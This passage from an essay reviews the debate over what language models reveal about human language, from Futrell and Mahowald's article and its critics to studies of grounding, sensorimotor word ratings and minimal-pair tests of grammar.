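This answers the claim that networks learn everything equally well, but it does not make good performance an explanation. To explain something about human language, researchers have to identify a network's learning biases and show that people share them. They have attempted this in experiments with impossible languages, and both sides cite the results.

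### Resnik's objection and the aliens

Resnik's commentary treats language models as more than counters of words, but questions what kind of explanation they can support at each of Marr's three levels. At the implementation level, he thinks networks and brains are too obviously different for the comparison to be useful. At the computational level, a model and a person may do similar things, but someone still has to connect this to a biologically plausible account of what happens in real time across the brain's specialised parts. At the algorithmic level, he sees no reason to expect a match.

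He illustrates the last point with imaginary aliens who learn to converse by reading. A complete description of their brains would explain human conversation only if human brains worked the same way, and the aliens' skill at conversation doesn't show that they do.

Futrell and Mahowald do expect some likeness, because of what Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call the contravariance principle. An easy problem, such as sorting a list of numbers, has many solutions, but a hard problem imposes many demands at once and leaves few, so different systems are more likely to arrive at similar ones. Their main example is vision, where a network built to classify photographs developed edge detectors in its early layers, much as the primate visual system does.

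Resnik doubts that this carries over, because language breaks down into very distinct subproblems, whereas recognising objects does not. Futrell and Mahowald reply that psycholinguists have exaggerated those divisions, and that people seem to process sound, grammar, meaning and context together. So far the principle gives researchers a reason to look for similar mechanisms in language, but they have found much less than they have in vision.

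Resnik also mentions that sharks locate prey by sensing electric fields while dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald reply that if dolphins were scientists and received some sharks to study, they would learn a great deal, starting with the fact that an animal can hunt without echoes. That is a good reason to study sharks, but it concedes part of Resnik's point, because the dolphins would still have to study dolphins to find out how echolocation works.

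### The String Statistics Strawman

Futrell and Mahowald think that much of the opposition to language models comes from a single inference, which they call the String Statistics Strawman. It has four steps:

1. Language is a formal system that generates grammatical sentences from structural representations.
2. Language models, like Markov models, are statistical models that learn from strings of words.
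3. Linguists have known since 1957 that the statistics of strings cannot characterise language as a formal system.
4. Therefore, language models do not model language as a formal system.

The kind of data a system learns from does not show what it can represent. Children learn to speak from a continuous stream of sound, but they can represent more than patterns of sound. A statistical model can also be hierarchical. A probabilistic context-free grammar, for example, has rules for building phrases out of smaller phrases and assigns each rule a probability.

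The sentence about the telescope shows how such a grammar works. Suppose the rule that attaches a phrase like "with a telescope" to a noun phrase has a probability of 0.1, the rule that attaches it to a verb phrase has a probability of 0.3, and the two analyses otherwise use the same rules. The probability of each analysis is the product of the probabilities of its rules, so the reading in which the linguist looks through the telescope is three times as probable as the other. The probability of the whole string is the sum of the probabilities of the two analyses. Someone who saw only this sum would not know that the system had considered any structure.

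At least one group of serious critics comes close to making the inference, though it has been called a strawman. Bolhuis and colleagues write that the probabilistic nature of language models is "in complete contrast to the recursive function" by which the mind builds structures. But the grammar in the telescope example is both probabilistic and recursive, so the two properties are compatible. This shows only that a language model *could* represent the structures that generative linguists describe. Futrell and Mahowald agree that experiments are needed to determine whether any particular model does.

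Even if models represent such structures, linguists will still disagree about who deserves the credit. Futrell and Mahowald favour the usage-based linguists. They write that a connectionist of the 1980s could look at today's models and say "see, I knew it could work!", whereas the models did not grow out of generative theory. R. Thomas McCoy points out in a commentary that a network may succeed because it has learned the structures that generative theory posits. Heinz and Rawski add that generative linguists have worked with neural networks for 30 years, in a framework called Optimality Theory. McCoy's point is the important one, because the history of a technique does not determine what a trained network contains.

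### Model systems and real patterns

Futrell and Mahowald argue that language models "do not replace linguistic theories". Linguists can use a network as a model system to show that a structure is learnable, develop hypotheses about how a brain might represent it, and perform interventions that would be impossible or unethical in people. But they need concepts from linguistic theory, such as "subject", to know what to look for.

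A network may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to a grammatical subject. Its choice between "is" and "are" may depend on many weights that also serve other functions. Futrell and Mahowald therefore rely on Daniel Dennett's idea of real patterns. Dennett imagined visitors from space who predict human behaviour from physics alone. They can calculate that a clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop, but they don't know that a person wants coffee. Their predictions are perfect, yet they miss a pattern that would make prediction far easier. For Dennett, wants and beliefs are real because they compress the facts in a way that helps us predict what will happen and work out what would have happened under different conditions. Futrell and Mahowald argue that grammatical subjects are real in the same sense, in both brains and networks.

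Their article illustrates compression with an example from arithmetic. Dividing 3,227 by 555 gives 5.8144144144…, with the block 144 repeating for ever. Anyone who has seen the pattern can work out the millionth decimal digit without doing the division. The 999,999 digits after the 8 make exactly 333,333 blocks, so the last digit is a 4. Finding regularities also helps a system predict text, so if grammar is one of them, training pushes the system towards it.

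Nefdt and Ladyman question this use of Dennett. A standard example of real patterns is the Game of Life, in which a few simple rules for switching cells on and off produce elaborate moving shapes. In the game, the simple theory describes the bottom level, whereas Futrell and Mahowald treat the bottom level as messy and the grammar above it as simple. Futrell and Mahowald reply that beliefs are a better comparison. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, though they may never have thought about it, and probably no particular thing in their heads corresponds to the belief.

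The reply is fair, but it also shows that the claim "linguistic structure is real" commits its proponents to little. Heinz and Rawski complain that the claim, in this sense, is a truism. A description can fit both a brain and a network without showing that the two work alike, so it doesn't answer Resnik's objection.

In a more ambitious commentary, Raphaël Millière accepts the account of real patterns but thinks it undersells research on networks' internal mechanisms. Such research can "test, in unprecedented detail, which algorithms statistical learners converge on". In one well-known study, researchers traced the parts of a network that control how it completes a certain kind of sentence. Each sentence mentions two people, such as Mary and John, and breaks off just before naming the person to whom John gave a drink, so the next word should be "Mary". Experimenters in this kind of work alter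 parts of a network and see whether its output changes as expected, which is much better evidence about an algorithm than a correct answer is.

Futrell and Mahowald share the enthusiasm but expect less tidy results, and warn that an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there. They also explain that finding a structure can be more informative than failing to find it. Suppose researchers looked for c-command, a relation between positions in the tree diagram of a sentence, and found a single artificial neuron that was active exactly when one word c-commanded another. This would show that a network can learn the relation without having it built in. If they found nothing, they might have used the wrong method, or the network might not use c-command even though people need it, or people might not need it either.

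### A dispute about meaning

Michael Goodale and Salvador Mascarenhas complain that the article neglects formal semantics, the mathematical study of how the meanings of words combine into the meanings of sentences. Formal semanticists mostly leave aside what individual words mean. They assume, for example, that the concept of a lion lets people tell lions from other things, and leave it to others to work out how.

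The disagreement centers on phrases such as "green tea", which means more than tea that is green but is not an opaque idiom like "kick the bucket". Futrell and Mahowald conclude that composition comes in degrees, and that networks are good at representing such mixtures. Goodale and Mascarenhas instead say that the phrase has both an ordinary compositional meaning, useful for tea that happens to be green, and a conventional use, and that only the similarity between the two comes in degrees. Their account explains the example without giving up strict rules of combination, so "green tea" alone can't show which view is right.

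Futrell and Mahowald answer with an analogy from genetics. Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance are still valuable, but it would be odd to study inheritance through them alone and ignore DNA. The analogy sets a demanding standard for their own side, because molecular biology explained why Mendel's laws hold, and no one has yet used language models to explain the rules of meaning in a similar way. Futrell and Mahowald suggest, as an idea to explore, that networks may have developed a version of formal semantics in which lists of numbers replace logical symbols.

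### Present limits

Futrell and Mahowald warn against treating the current limits of language models as permanent, which they call the "As Good As It Gets Assumption". There is a precedent in linguistics. In 1987, David Rumelhart and James McClelland published a neural network that formed the past tense of English verbs. Much of Steven Pinker and Alan Prince's 1988 critique of it concerned "Wickelphones", the odd units of sound that the network used. Futrell and Mahowald agree that the units were a poor choice, but later networks dropped them, so that criticism applied to one program and not to neural networks in general.

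The warning is reasonable, but a defender could use it to excuse any failure by saying that a future model might succeed. It is most useful when the critic attributes a limit to a design choice that researchers can change, as with Wickelphones.

Some current limits come from how the research is done. Mark Dingemanse and Christine Cuskley point out that thousands of papers relied on *text-davinci-002*, a model that OpenAI suddenly withdrew in late 2023. One of those studies, which argued that language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics, reported that the available replacement was less capable, so nobody can properly repeat the work. Futrell and Mahowald reply that researchers can use open models such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers publish how they trained them. This solves the problem for experiments on those models, but it does not help linguists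 who want to explain the abilities of the leading assistants, whose training data remain secret.

### Stronger claims for language models

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi published *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, which Futrell and Mahowald place at one extreme of the debate. On this view, decades of work on grammar contributed nothing useful to the only machines that use language as people do, so linguists should rebuild their theory on neural networks. Rawski and Baumont replied with the one-page *Modern language models refute nothing*.

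Futrell and Mahowald think Piantadosi's view discards hard-won discoveries, and their example from physics also counts against it. In the early nineteenth century, Newton's mechanics did not resolve the pressing questions about steam engines. Sadi Carnot developed a separate theory of these engines in 1824, which eventually led physicists to the concept of entropy. Engineers had found something Newton's theory lacked without refuting it. Similarly, a grammar that doesn't help anyone build a chatbot may still correctly describe what speakers know.

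Ben Ambridge, who studies how children learn language, makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. Ambridge would "uninvent" large language models if possible, but sees them as proof that a learner can acquire a productive grammar from individual sentences without starting from abstract rules and categories. Pinker ridiculed this idea in 1979. He argued that a learner who relied on shared contexts would hear "must fish", "eat fish" and "eat rabbits" and conclude that "must rabbits" was English too. Language models rely on shared contexts and don't write "must rabbits". Their success refutes the claim that such learning is impossible, but doesn't show whether children learn this way.

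*Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) goes further than Futrell and Mahowald's article. Lupyan writes, "What counts is use!" People use language to infer what others think, to cooperate and to persuade. If a model does this well enough to pass the Turing test but does not conform to minimalist syntax, the current version of Chomsky's theory, then Lupyan concludes "so much the worse for minimalist syntax".

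Lupyan also answers the argument from "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with an informal experiment in which people and GPT-5 tried to write sentences that were grammatical but as meaningless as possible. One was "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Human judges rated the two sets as about equally meaningless and could not reliably tell which sentences GPT-5 had written. In preliminary tests, models with only pretraining did worse. They could write implausible sentences such as "A cat barks at the dog" but struggled to write meaningless ones. The ability seems to appear after a little instruction tuning, even when the tuning data contain no judgements about grammar. So models can separate grammar from sense when asked, as English speakers must do to recognize Chomsky's sentence as grammatical.

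Two of Lupyan's arguments are weaker than they seem. Lupyan asks whether the 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT are "credulous dolts" who can't tell competent language from parroting, but the Eliza effect shows that people needn't be dolts to credit even simple programs with understanding. A model's competent use of language also doesn't directly refute minimalist syntax, because that theory describes what human speakers know, and a machine could perform the same way with different knowledge, as Resnik's aliens might.

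### Tests of competence

Chomsky distinguished a speaker's knowledge of grammar (competence) from the use of that knowledge (performance). A tired speaker may say "the keys to the cabinet is" and still know the rule. Danny Fox and Roni Katzir object that a language model has only performance, with no error-free knowledge behind its errors. Futrell and Mahowald reply that nobody observes competence directly in people either. Linguists infer it from behaviour, including judgements about sentences, and could do the same for a network. Futrell and Mahowald add that researchers can distinguish the information a network holds from its success in using it.

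It is hard to choose tests that show whether a language model has learned linguistic structure. In a 2025 paper, Elliot Murphy and colleagues asked language models to draw the syntactic tree of "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John". The sentence has three subjects but only two verbs, which is easy to miss. Murphy and colleagues concluded from such failures that the models lack fundamental principles of linguistic structure. Lupyan calls the argument absurd, because a competent five-year-old can't draw a syntactic tree either.

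In another question, Murphy and colleagues define "glart" as both a group of alien creatures and the action of pleasing, and ask whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald write that even as professional linguists they weren't sure how to answer. When they tried the question on Claude Opus 4.6, it gave the intended answer and added that the answer might change if "glart" did not assign its subject and object the way "please" does.

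Asking a language model about grammar tests its explicit knowledge of grammar, which many speakers lack. A formal grammar written on paper could not answer any questions at all. A wrong answer therefore shows little about whether a model has learned the grammar. A correct answer is also weak evidence, since a model may answer by recalling linguistics textbooks and write its ordinary sentences by some other means.

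*Airplanes Aren't Birds*, a 2026 paper, argues that tests of human competence do not transfer to models, a worry that Mitchell and Krakauer share. Anyone who accepts this has to discount the model failures that Murphy and colleagues report as well as models' impressive exam results. Researchers can still design tests for models, with suitable controls, and check the results by intervening inside the network.

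Participants in the exchange repeatedly compare language models with aeroplanes, but they draw different conclusions. Futrell and Mahowald note that bird wings and aeroplane wings both have to obey aerodynamics, just as people and models both have to handle language word by word. Culbertson and colleagues answer that birds evolved to survive and reproduce while aeroplanes are built to carry passengers cheaply, and that these purposes explain many of the differences between them. Luca Capone and Alessandro Lenci observe that scientists could learn aerodynamics from aeroplanes only because aeroplanes really fly. They doubt that language models do the equivalent, which they take to be connecting forms with meanings. They would still use the models to test linguistic theories, provided the theories come first and developers make the models more like human learners.

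### What would count against each side

Bolhuis and colleagues write that a language model in its present probabilistic form "can never be" the real thing, so nothing such a model achieved could change their conclusion. Two other critics, Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell, consider models falsified as accounts of human learning because they easily learn some impossible languages. But this objection would not apply to a model that learned human languages from as much data as a child gets and failed to learn the impossible ones.

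Futrell and Mahowald reject that test, because a model could share some human biases and be informative without being limited to human languages. But they would call it "a striking victory for generativism" if networks turned out to use the formal machinery of generative theory. They would also find it informative if networks could not learn certain structures from the amount of data a human gets, or if they could learn English but not languages of other types. They allow that such findings might show their thesis to be too optimistic.

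Heinz and Rawski call language models a "scientific embarrassment" for as long as the models reveal no new linguistic phenomena and offer no deeper explanations of known ones. Futrell and Mahowald believe the models have begun to yield such discoveries, and cite the bias against rules that depend on every element, such as one requiring an odd number of ones. In their view, linguists had overlooked properties like this in human language or given them little attention. If they are right, this is a modest example of the discoveries Heinz and Rawski want.

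The two sides would also draw opposite conclusions from some of the same results. Suppose researchers searched a fluent model thoroughly and established that it did not use a structure that generative linguists consider essential. A generative linguist could conclude that the model produces language differently from people. Lupyan expects any structure that is necessary for using language to appear in the models, and so could conclude that speakers don't need it. To choose between these conclusions, researchers would need separate evidence that people use the structure.

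## How much word meaning can be learned from text

Every text contains evidence of grammar, because grammar governs which words appear and in what order. Most words, however, are about things outside the text. Someone who has never come across a lemon might read the word "lemon" two hundred times in a cookery book. How much of the word's meaning they could learn this way depends partly on what the meaning of a word is, and the main theories of meaning lead to different expectations about a text-only model.

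### The symbol grounding problem

According to one theory, words mean something to people because some of them connect to what people see, hear and do. Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* illustrates this theory with the example of learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, which Bender and Koller used in their argument. Harnad calls this difficult for someone learning Chinese as a second language, though code-breakers have managed something similar with ancient languages. But he thinks nobody could learn Chinese as a *first* language this way, with no other language or experience of the world to fall back on.

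A text-only model is in a position similar to that of a person trying to learn a first language from a dictionary alone, which would be impossible. The comparison isn't exact, because the model's training text also contains stories, recipes and arguments, which show how people use words.

Harnad was criticising programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he saw neural networks as part of the solution. A network could learn which features of an image distinguish a horse from a mule or a donkey, and the word "horse" could then name that category. Further words could get their meaning from descriptions of the form "An X is a Y that is Z", so someone who can recognise horses and stripes could learn from a sentence what a zebra is. Harnad's theory therefore allows people to learn much of their vocabulary from other words, provided that they first learn some words through their senses.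 A text-only network is the kind of learner Harnad wanted, but it has no words learned through the senses to build on.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, start from a different theory, in which a word's meaning lies mostly in how its concept relates to other concepts. Their main example is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see or exist only online, and people would still call it a stamp if someone paid for it and used it to get a letter delivered. Nobody has considered every possible stamp, so Piantadosi and Hill argue that the things a word refers to cannot determine the concept, and that its links to "payment", "letter" and "delivery" matter more. People can also think about justice, which has no visible referent, and about an aphid-sized accordion, which doesn't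 exist.

A text-only learner can pick up many of these links, because the people who wrote the text used the concepts as they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. They also cite evidence for what Julian Michael only imagined in his story about the octopus and the colour words. A team led by Mostafa Abdou found that a model trained on text recovers key parts of the geometry of colours (which colours lie close to which). Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick found that language models could align their internal relations with real ones after a few examples.

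The postage stamp example shows that appearance doesn't determine what counts as a stamp, but perception may still contribute to the word's meaning. "Letter" and "payment" need meanings too, and a follower of Harnad can insist that the chain of definitions ends at something people have seen or handled. Piantadosi and Hill partly agree. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, and they expect perception and action to enrich a model's concepts, as chemistry enriched the concept of water. But they see no reason to call the concepts meaningless until then.

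### Reference inherited from other speakers

Relations among words do not determine what a word refers to, as a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, with a liquid that seems exactly like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on Earth and Twin Earth would have said the same things about "water" while referring to different liquids.

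In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that reference depends largely on a word's history. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano even though the only thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not be saying anything about anyone because, unlike Luke, they don't belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to beeches when they say "beech", partly because they defer to experts.

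The words in a model's training text have histories of this kind. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words may therefore refer, if the model counts as a member of the community. They find its membership plausible, since chatbots interact in linguistically ordinary ways, but they do not claim to have proved it. One could object that a speaker refers to Peano only if he intends to. They answer that Luke's intentions can't explain how he refers to Peano if they rest on his beliefs, because those beliefs would pick out Gödel.

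Bender and Koller asked whether a language model could *learn* what its words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the words refer, even if the model doesn't know what they refer to, so their argument does not refute Bender and Koller's. A model might refer to beeches without being able to pick one out, as many people do.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière discuss the possibility that reference depends on how training shapes a model's internal states. Suppose human raters reward correct answers about rivers, and training preserves an internal state because it corresponds to facts about rivers. On this view, the state could be about rivers even though the model has never perceived one.

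These theories make different predictions about how well a text-only model can say how strongly people experience a lemon through taste. The model should answer badly if such knowledge has to come through the senses, but about as well as people's talk about lemons allows if the knowledge lies in the relations among words. The theory of inherited reference makes no prediction, because a speaker can refer to Peano while being wrong about him. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises Ellie Pavlick's view that researchers should study the models' representations to settle whether they have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

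### Ratings of 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models with people on about 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on scales such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete their meanings are, and Xu and colleagues used seven of these. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each concept through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of five body parts, such as the hand and arm.

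Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, were trained on text without images, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. All four got nearly the same instructions as the human raters. But when the researchers asked how much "you" experience a concept, ChatGPT kept replying that it had no body, so they asked how much "human beings" experience it instead.

The researchers measured agreement with a Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the model and the people rank the words in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The table gives some of the results. The figures for imagining, sight, and feet and legs come from *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study.

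| Scale | GPT-3.5 (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) |
|---|---|---|
| How good or bad (valence) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| How exciting or calming (arousal) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| How concrete | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| How easy to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experienced through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experienced through feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

In the 2023 version, GPT-3.5's median correlation was 0.64 on the seven Glasgow scales and 0.35 on the eleven sensory and motor scales. GPT-4's medians were 0.77 and 0.57. However, GPT-3.5 judged how easy something is to imagine, which Xu and colleagues class as non-sensory, as badly as it judged how much people experience it through sight.

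Because the human raters also disagreed with one another, the researchers tested whether a single run of a model agreed with an individual person less well than two people agreed with each other. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the motor scales. GPT-4 was the model in all six of those sensory and motor comparisons.

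Xu and colleagues also compared how the words relate to one another. "Pasta" and "roses" may both get high ratings for smell, but people consider pasta more like noodles than roses once they take taste and appearance into account. The ChatGPT models arranged the words nearly as well by their sensory ratings as by their non-sensory ones, but much worse by their motor ratings. The Google models were clearly worse on both sensory and motor ratings.

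The word "flower" illustrates the pattern. The 2023 paper compares ratings of the word from people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' ratings are close to people's for emotion and mental imagery, but differ markedly for how much people experience flowers through the senses and bodily movement. Text contains plenty of evidence about how people feel about flowers, including accounts of weddings and birthdays and phrases like "this flower smells joyous", an example Xu and colleagues give. But few writers mention that people pick flowers with their hands and hardly use their torsos, because readers already know this.

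Language models may give poor motor ratings because people leave much of what they know about actions out of their writing. Xu and colleagues consider this explanation, and also the possibility that knowledge of actions depends more on having a body than knowledge of colours does. The ratings fit both explanations. It would help to compare ratings for actions that people describe at length, such as dance steps, with ratings for actions they seldom mention.

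Some of the low scores also reflect how the models handled the task. GPT-3.5 was inconsistent across its four rounds of ratings. On a measure where 1 is perfect consistency, it scored 0.93 for valence but only 0.28 for sight and between 0.20 and 0.30 for the parts of the body. Low consistency limits how closely a model's ratings can match people's. The wording of the question mattered too. GPT-4's ratings for the hand and arm had a correlation of 0.66 with people's, but its ratings for grasping had a correlation of 0.88 with a separate set of human judgements about objects, so a model can evidently learn a good deal about which things people grasp without physical experience.

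The tests may also overestimate the models, because both sets of human ratings were already public and the models may have been trained on them. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) describes a way around this problem. The researchers tried to predict people's ratings from simple numerical representations of words, which record patterns of word use, and tested the predictions on words they had held back.

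### What training on images changed

GPT-4's ratings agreed with people's better than GPT-3.5's did, and Xu and colleagues investigated whether training on images was the reason. They reasoned that images should help most on scales closely related to sight. In the human ratings, for example, how easy something is to imagine correlates at 0.69 with how much people experience it through sight, while how much they experience it through taste correlates at only 0.01. The gains were larger on scales more closely related to sight. The strength of that relation accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and about 26% in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

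Training on images may explain GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, but the two models also differ in many ways that OpenAI has not disclosed, and the rest of the evidence is mixed. According to the 2023 paper, GPT-4 agreed with individuals about as well as they agreed with one another on taste, among other scales, although photographs reveal little about taste. Gemini also learned from images but did not reach that level on any sensory scale. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, did about as well as GPT-4, which they take as support for their main finding that models still struggle with sensory and motor features. But DeepSeek-V3 learned from text without images, so its result weakens the case that images made the difference.

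A study of newer models gives more reason for doubt. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including five for the senses and one for a person's own movement. Their correlations are based on the ratings themselves rather than the words' rankings, so they are not directly comparable with Xu and colleagues'.

| Model | Trained on images | Senses | Own movement |
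|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | yes | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 3 8B | no | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3-VL 8B | yes | 0.30 | 0.56 |

Qwen 3 8B, a small model trained without images, came close to the leading systems on the senses and did much better than its counterpart with vision. Larger models often did better. Llama 3.1, also trained without images, scored −0.16 with 8 billion weights and 0.73 with 70 billion. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a model can learn how people use their senses only through senses of its own.

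Movement is still a weak point, and larger models were not consistently better at it. However, the comparison depends on a single scale, so it provides only limited evidence about the body as a whole.

### Training a model on human ratings

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, found that fine-tuning easily brings out some of this knowledge. At first, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how strongly words relate to sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's ratings, even though the model can process images. After they trained it further on human ratings of 2,358 English words, the correlation on a separate set of words rose above 0.8 for seven of the eleven sensory and motor scales.

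The original model rated "shouter" similarly across the scales. After the extra training, it rated the word high on hearing and on actions of the mouth, as people do. Training on Dutch ratings also improved the model's English ratings. Although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses, training on them improved the model's ratings for parts of the body too.

This training gave the model no new senses, yet the model improved even on words whose ratings it had not received. The network probably already contained much of the relevant information, and the ratings taught it how to use the scales. But the ratings came from people with bodies, so they gave the model a small link to human experience, like the one in Michael's colour story.

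The training format also mattered, as training on questions and answers about the same kind of information barely improved the model's ratings. A low rating score may therefore show that a model handles rating scales badly, and a high one doesn't guarantee that it will use the knowledge in other tasks.

### Using sensory knowledge unasked

A rating scale tells the model which feature to consider, whereas people often think of such features unprompted. In a standard experiment, participants read that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky, then see a picture and say whether the sentence mentioned the object shown. They tend to respond faster or more accurately if the eagle's wings are spread than if they are folded, although the sentence doesn't mention wings. Many psychologists conclude that people understand a sentence partly by simulating what it describes.

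*Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (Jones, Bergen and Trott, 2024) adapted this experiment for multimodal models. The main model, ImageBind, represents sentences, images and sounds as points in a shared numerical space. If these representations capture the implied shape, the sentence about the sky should lie closer to the image of the eagle with spread wings, and "The ranger saw the eagle in the nest" should lie closer to the image of the eagle with folded wings.

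ImageBind passed this test for shape and for colour, such as whether a sentence implied black or milky coffee. It failed for orientation, apparent size and loudness. For example, it did not reliably match a sentence about swinging a bat to an image of a horizontal bat, or a sentence about a baby crying in the next crib to a louder cry. Three other models of images and text were also sensitive to shape, but only one was sensitive to colour. In a further experiment, the models' sensitivity to these features did not fully explain people's responses.

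These were fairly small systems that matched captions to pictures or sounds, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Jones and colleagues also point out that readers in the human experiment might first infer in an abstract form that the bat is horizontal, and that any mental picture might be a by-product. If so, even a perfect match between models and people would not show that either understands language by simulation.

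Chlapanis and colleagues tested much newer models for unprompted associations, using words instead of pictures. They gave the models 293 abstract nouns and asked for the first four properties or situations that came to mind for each. For "art", a person might think of a colourful painting or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups: sensory and motor content, emotions and inner states, social content, and verbal associations. They then compared the kinds of answers people and models gave for each word.

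In a study by Chlapanis and colleagues, no model's average correlation with people exceeded about 0.37, while two groups of people would have correlated with each other at about 0.97. The models gave too many verbal associations and too few emotions, and they resembled one another more than they resembled people. Larger models were no better. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26, while the much smaller Qwen 3 8B reached 0.37. But when the researchers named the features and asked for ratings, the best model reached an average of 0.76. The researchers give two estimates of human agreement on that task, 0.89 and 0.78, so the best model was either somewhat below people or almost level with them.

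They conclude that models can recover these aspects of meaning when asked but don't use them as people do. Their own figures don't support their view that this gap is specific to abstract words. In a second listing experiment, the best model reached only 0.53 on concrete words, while human agreement was above 0.9.

The conclusion describes the answers reasonably well, but the answers may not show how the models represent the words. Developers train assistants to give informative replies, and a person defining "justice" for an examiner might also leave out how injustice feels. Chlapanis and colleagues looked inside two Gemma models and found features whose activity correlated with people's ratings, often at 0.6 to 0.8. Strengthening the feature for social content in one of the models raised the share of social answers by 14.7%. So these networks contained at least some of the information,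 even though they used little of it in their ordinary lists.

### What people born blind know about colour

People who have been blind from birth also learn about colour without seeing it. Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which blind people represent colour concepts and respond to them much as sighted people do. In a 2021 study by Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues, blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups judged that two bananas are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. The blind participants had missed some individual facts but understood well why things have the colours they do.

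The evidence from blind people supports Piantadosi and Hill's view that much of a word's meaning comes from relations among concepts. It is weaker evidence about text-only models, because blind people still have their other senses and these models have none. Blind learners can handle a banana, notice that black surfaces get hot in the sun and ask what a word means. Helen Keller likewise had touch and a teacher to help her. Blind learners also need far less language than the models do. Xu and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's training text is equivalent to 20,000 years of human reading.

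Colour also shows that knowledge, reference and experience don't always occur together. A woman born blind may know that red is closer to orange than to blue. When she says "red", she refers to the same colour as everyone else, because she belongs to the same community of speakers. But she has never experienced red. A model's agreement with human ratings is evidence of knowledge about what words stand for. The model could rate the smell of flowers perfectly without ever smelling anything, and by Mandelkern and Linzen's argument its word "flower" could refer to flowers even if all its ratings were wrong. If the experience of red is part of the meaning of "red", then people born blind lack part of that meaning too.

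## Whether models learn the grammar people learn, and from comparable evidence

Text gives a learner better evidence of grammar than of the parts of word meaning that depend on bodily experience, and the fluency of language models suggests that they have used that evidence well. But fluency alone doesn't show that a model has learned the same rules as English speakers, or that it could have learned them from what a child hears. If a network trained on trillions of words learns a rule, a learner with no built-in grammar can acquire that rule from text. But to show that children acquire it in the same way, researchers need models that learn from similar evidence, make similar errors and pass through similar stages.

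### Minimal pairs

Raw probability is a poor test of grammar because it also reflects word frequency, length and plausibility. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹, roughly 64 times that of the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" (about 2⁻⁵⁵). Futrell and Mahowald point out that the same factors influence people's reading times and even their judgements of grammar, so experimenters have to control for them with people too.

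Researchers usually test a model's grammar with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and one not. For example, they give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. Everything before the verb is the same, so rare words and odd subject matter can't affect the comparison. A model that counted only sequences of up to four words could not solve this problem, because the sequence from "keys" to "are" is five words long.

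One verb form may still be more common than the other, so experimenters also vary the subject.

| Beginning | "is" | "are" |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | grammatical | ungrammatical |
| The keys to the cabinet | ungrammatical | grammatical |

A model that always gave "is" the higher probability would get only the first row right. In one set of such sentences, GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability every time after a plural subject and 79% of the time after a singular one. People were right 85% of the time. "Is" was always more probable after a singular subject than after a plural one, so the subject shifted its probability in the right direction even where GPT-2 ranked the wrong verb higher.

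Another method keeps the probabilities of whole sentences but corrects them for length and word frequency. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes a score called SLOR, which Jey Han Lau and colleagues used in 2017:

SLOR(S) = (log P_model(S) − log P_words(S)) / |S|

P_model is the probability the model assigns to the sentence S, P_words is the probability S would have if each word occurred independently, and |S| is the number of words in S. Suppose that word frequencies alone would give the snail string a probability of 2⁻⁴⁴ and the crustacean sentence 2⁻⁶². With logarithms to base 2, the snail string scores (−49 + 44) / 4 = −1.25 and the crustacean sentence scores (−55 + 62) / 4 = 1.75, so the grammatical sentence now scores higher.

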